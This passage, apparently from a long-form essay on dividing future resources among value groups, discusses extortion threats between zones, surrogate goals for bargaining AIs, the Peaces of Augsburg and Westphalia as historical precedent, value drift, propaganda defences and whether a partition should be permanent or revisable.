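Defences also can't protect people from threats against things they care about elsewhere. Suppose Ines has 100 star systems and cares about animals everywhere. Jude, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to torment vast numbers of them in one of his systems unless she gives him 20 of hers. She would give up 30 to prevent it, so she agrees. But she is worse off than if Jude had never existed, and other people have learned that threatening her works. If four of them make the same demand and she keeps agreeing, she will have nothing left.

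Someone with no preferences about other zones would be immune to this kind of extortion, so it falls hardest on people with the widest moral concern. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good values may also be less willing to make threats. Such people could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

Ines could adopt a policy of never paying, which would leave Jude nothing to gain if he believed her. But Jude might already have programmed an AI to carry out the threat automatically. If each of them makes a binding commitment before learning of the other's, the animals suffer and nobody gains.

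Even a few such cases could ruin an otherwise excellent future, just as a single abusive zone could. In an example from Forethought, carrying out threats takes up 1% of all resources. If harm counts as much as good, the total value falls only from 100 to 98. If harm counts 100 times as much, the total is −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Someone who doesn't think suffering matters more than happiness might still give harm this much weight if they think that good things eventually stop adding value while each further harm remains as bad as the last.

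The argument shows how much threats could matter, but not how likely people are to carry them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the subject closely, and that little has been published about it because learning about threats may encourage people to make them. They still think preventing threats is worth large sacrifices.

A floor rule against tormenting animals would make Jude's threat illegal, but no list of rules could cover everything that somebody hates. Jude could also threaten to hold noisy markets on the day of rest that one faith wants everyone to keep, unless the faith paid him. The authority could forbid people to take up a practice just to get paid for stopping. It would then have to judge motives, because offering to cancel the markets for payment is a fair moral trade if Jude had always planned to hold them.

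Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent future suffering, suggested a way to make threats less harmful. Ines could give the AI that bargains for her a "surrogate goal", such as an equally strong wish to prevent something harmless. Jude might then threaten to do the harmless thing instead, and no animals would suffer if he did it. But he would have to believe that the goal was genuine, and Ines might still lose her star systems.

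### Augsburg and Westphalia

The Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred mostly German territories, tried a partition by religion in 1555. The Peace of Augsburg let most princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own lands. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave with their families, once they had paid any taxes and feudal dues.

This arrangement followed the rulers' values, not the residents'. Between 1556 and 1583, successive rulers of the Palatinate made it Lutheran, then Calvinist, then Lutheran, then Calvinist again. The settlement also did not protect Calvinists, including the Calvinist rulers, or smaller groups such as the Anabaptists.

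Another gap in the settlement concerned bishops who ruled territories. It required a bishop who became a Protestant to give up his lands, but Protestants never accepted this rule. In 1582 the archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep his lands. He was one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, and three of the others were Protestant, so Protestants would have had a majority if he had succeeded. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out. As in Fearon's model, one transfer of territory would have changed every later bargain.

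The emperor was the enforcer, and as a Catholic he wasn't neutral. In 1607 the duke of Bavaria occupied the mostly Protestant city of Donauwörth to carry out the emperor's judgment against it for disrupting Catholic processions. He then made the city Catholic. Protestant princes formed a military alliance the next year, and Catholic princes formed their own in 1609.

The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 with a revolt in Bohemia. In 1629, while his armies were winning, Emperor Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to return all the church lands they had taken since 1552. He claimed to be enforcing the Peace of Augsburg, but Protestants saw him as using his strength to take what they had held for decades. By 1648 the war had killed perhaps a fifth of the empire's people. Religion was only one cause, since Catholic France fought on the same side as Protestant Sweden.

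The Peace of Westphalia ended the war in 1648 and repaired several of these faults:

- Calvinists gained the same legal protection as Lutherans and Catholics.
- In most places, each church got back what it had held at the start of 1624. A ruler who later changed religion could no longer make his subjects follow.
- Dissenters who had worshipped publicly in 1624 could continue, and many others could worship at home.
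- Catholics and Protestants in the imperial assembly discussed religious questions separately and had to agree, so neither side could outvote the other.
- France and Sweden guaranteed the treaties and could intervene if someone broke them.

Under the new rules, Saxony stayed Lutheran when its ruler became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown. But the Habsburg emperors exempted most of their own lands, and enforcement elsewhere was uneven. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered about 20,000 Protestants to leave. Those without land had eight days, although the treaty promised three years. Most of the exiles found a home in Prussia because its king wanted settlers.

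On religion, the treaties of Westphalia limited what princes could do to their own subjects and let foreign powers enforce the limits. This is nearly the opposite of the common view, which Ramsahoye repeats, that Westphalia established the principle that states don't interfere in one another's internal affairs. The empire had no further religious war on that scale before it dissolved in 1806. Exhaustion may explain part of this, but the treaties also dealt with two earlier problems. The shares had been in dispute and the judge had belonged to one side, and a right to leave had not been enough to keep the peace under those conditions.

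### Slow change

A partition's borders can last for centuries while the people inside them change. Some zones may drift from their founding ideals, while others may stop changing altogether, because people could one day live indefinitely or alter their own minds. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a believer who chooses to become unshakeably certain of a religion, and expects that social pressure could lead many people to do something similar. If a zone's members were required to alter their minds in this way to prove their loyalty, they would never finish working out what they valued.

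Competition could also change the balance between zones without any fighting. Suppose two zones start equally rich, but one saves more, so its wealth grows by 3% a year instead of 2%. After 500 years it will be about 131 times as rich as the other. *Stratified Utopia* cites Robin Hanson's prediction that competition will eventually favour whoever plans furthest ahead. Patient people might be saving to help others, but they might also be saving to enjoy themselves for longer or to spread a mistaken ideology.

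Fixed borders and a ban on selling land would slow this down. But if any space remains unclaimed, the groups that most want to expand will tend to take it, and a growing proportion of people will live under values that favour expansion. Ramsahoye thinks these groups might accept a partition because a secure share is better than a war they could lose. They might also only pretend to accept it until they are strong enough to break the agreement.

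Ramsahoye wants strong defences, including protection from AI-designed propaganda, against cultures that try to spread everywhere. If these defences fail, Ramsahoye would exclude such a culture from the system or possibly even eliminate it. This would bring back the original dilemma in a worse form, because an authority that is allowed to destroy a community for being too persuasive endangers every community with missionaries.

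Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of Ramsahoye's article, describes a "symmetry problem" with such defences. Closed borders and information filters protect a community from takeover, but they also trap its members, silence dissenters and keep out ideas people could learn from. These barriers can spread without anyone imposing them from above. If one zone's propaganda becomes hard to resist, its neighbours will put up filters, and zones that prefer openness may have to do the same or disappear.

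Aggarwal thinks the answer depends on whether defences can be selective, which nobody yet knows. A zone might block AI messages tailored to each resident's weaknesses but allow letters, books and visitors. It could also let each adult turn the filter off. Leaders who feared losing members would dislike that rule, but it would show whether the filter was protecting residents or confining them.

### Permanent or open to revision?

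If the division were permanent, Holm would have no reason to attack, because Vale could never demand more, and small communities wouldn't have to defend their shares again in every generation. But permanence would also preserve every early mistake, including shares that reflected who was powerful at the time and floor rules that left out some kind of victim. People who were still working out their values would be stuck with a division based on their first guesses.

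A revisable division avoids this lock-in but gives people something to fight over. Zones would prepare for each review by growing, forming alliances or making threats, and those that expected to lose would resist holding one, as happened with Lebanon's census.

A treaty with an end date could be a compromise, but it would have to last a long time. Suppose an enforcer could guarantee the 65–35 split for 100 years, after which Vale could demand whatever its strength allowed. The treaty would be worth about 458 units to Holm, less than the 600 it expects from attacking now. Holm would prefer peace only if the guarantee lasted at least about 230 years, and a zone that cared more about the distant future would want a longer one.

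Small, predictable changes would be safer than one large renegotiation, because large, sudden shifts in power are the most likely to cause war. If each review could reduce a zone's share by at most 5% of its current size, a zone that lost every time would still have just over half its original share after 13 reviews. The bans on attacking other zones and on holding people prisoner could be much harder to change than the shares.

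The review dates would need the same protection. MacAskill warns in his Forethought essay of "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to make themselves secure for 20 more, then another 40. An authority that could postpone one review could use the delay to prevent any further review.

Settling space slowly would also help. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread settlement to keep options open. If the first division turns out to be a mistake, the authority can easily reassign an empty galaxy, but not one where trillions of people already live.
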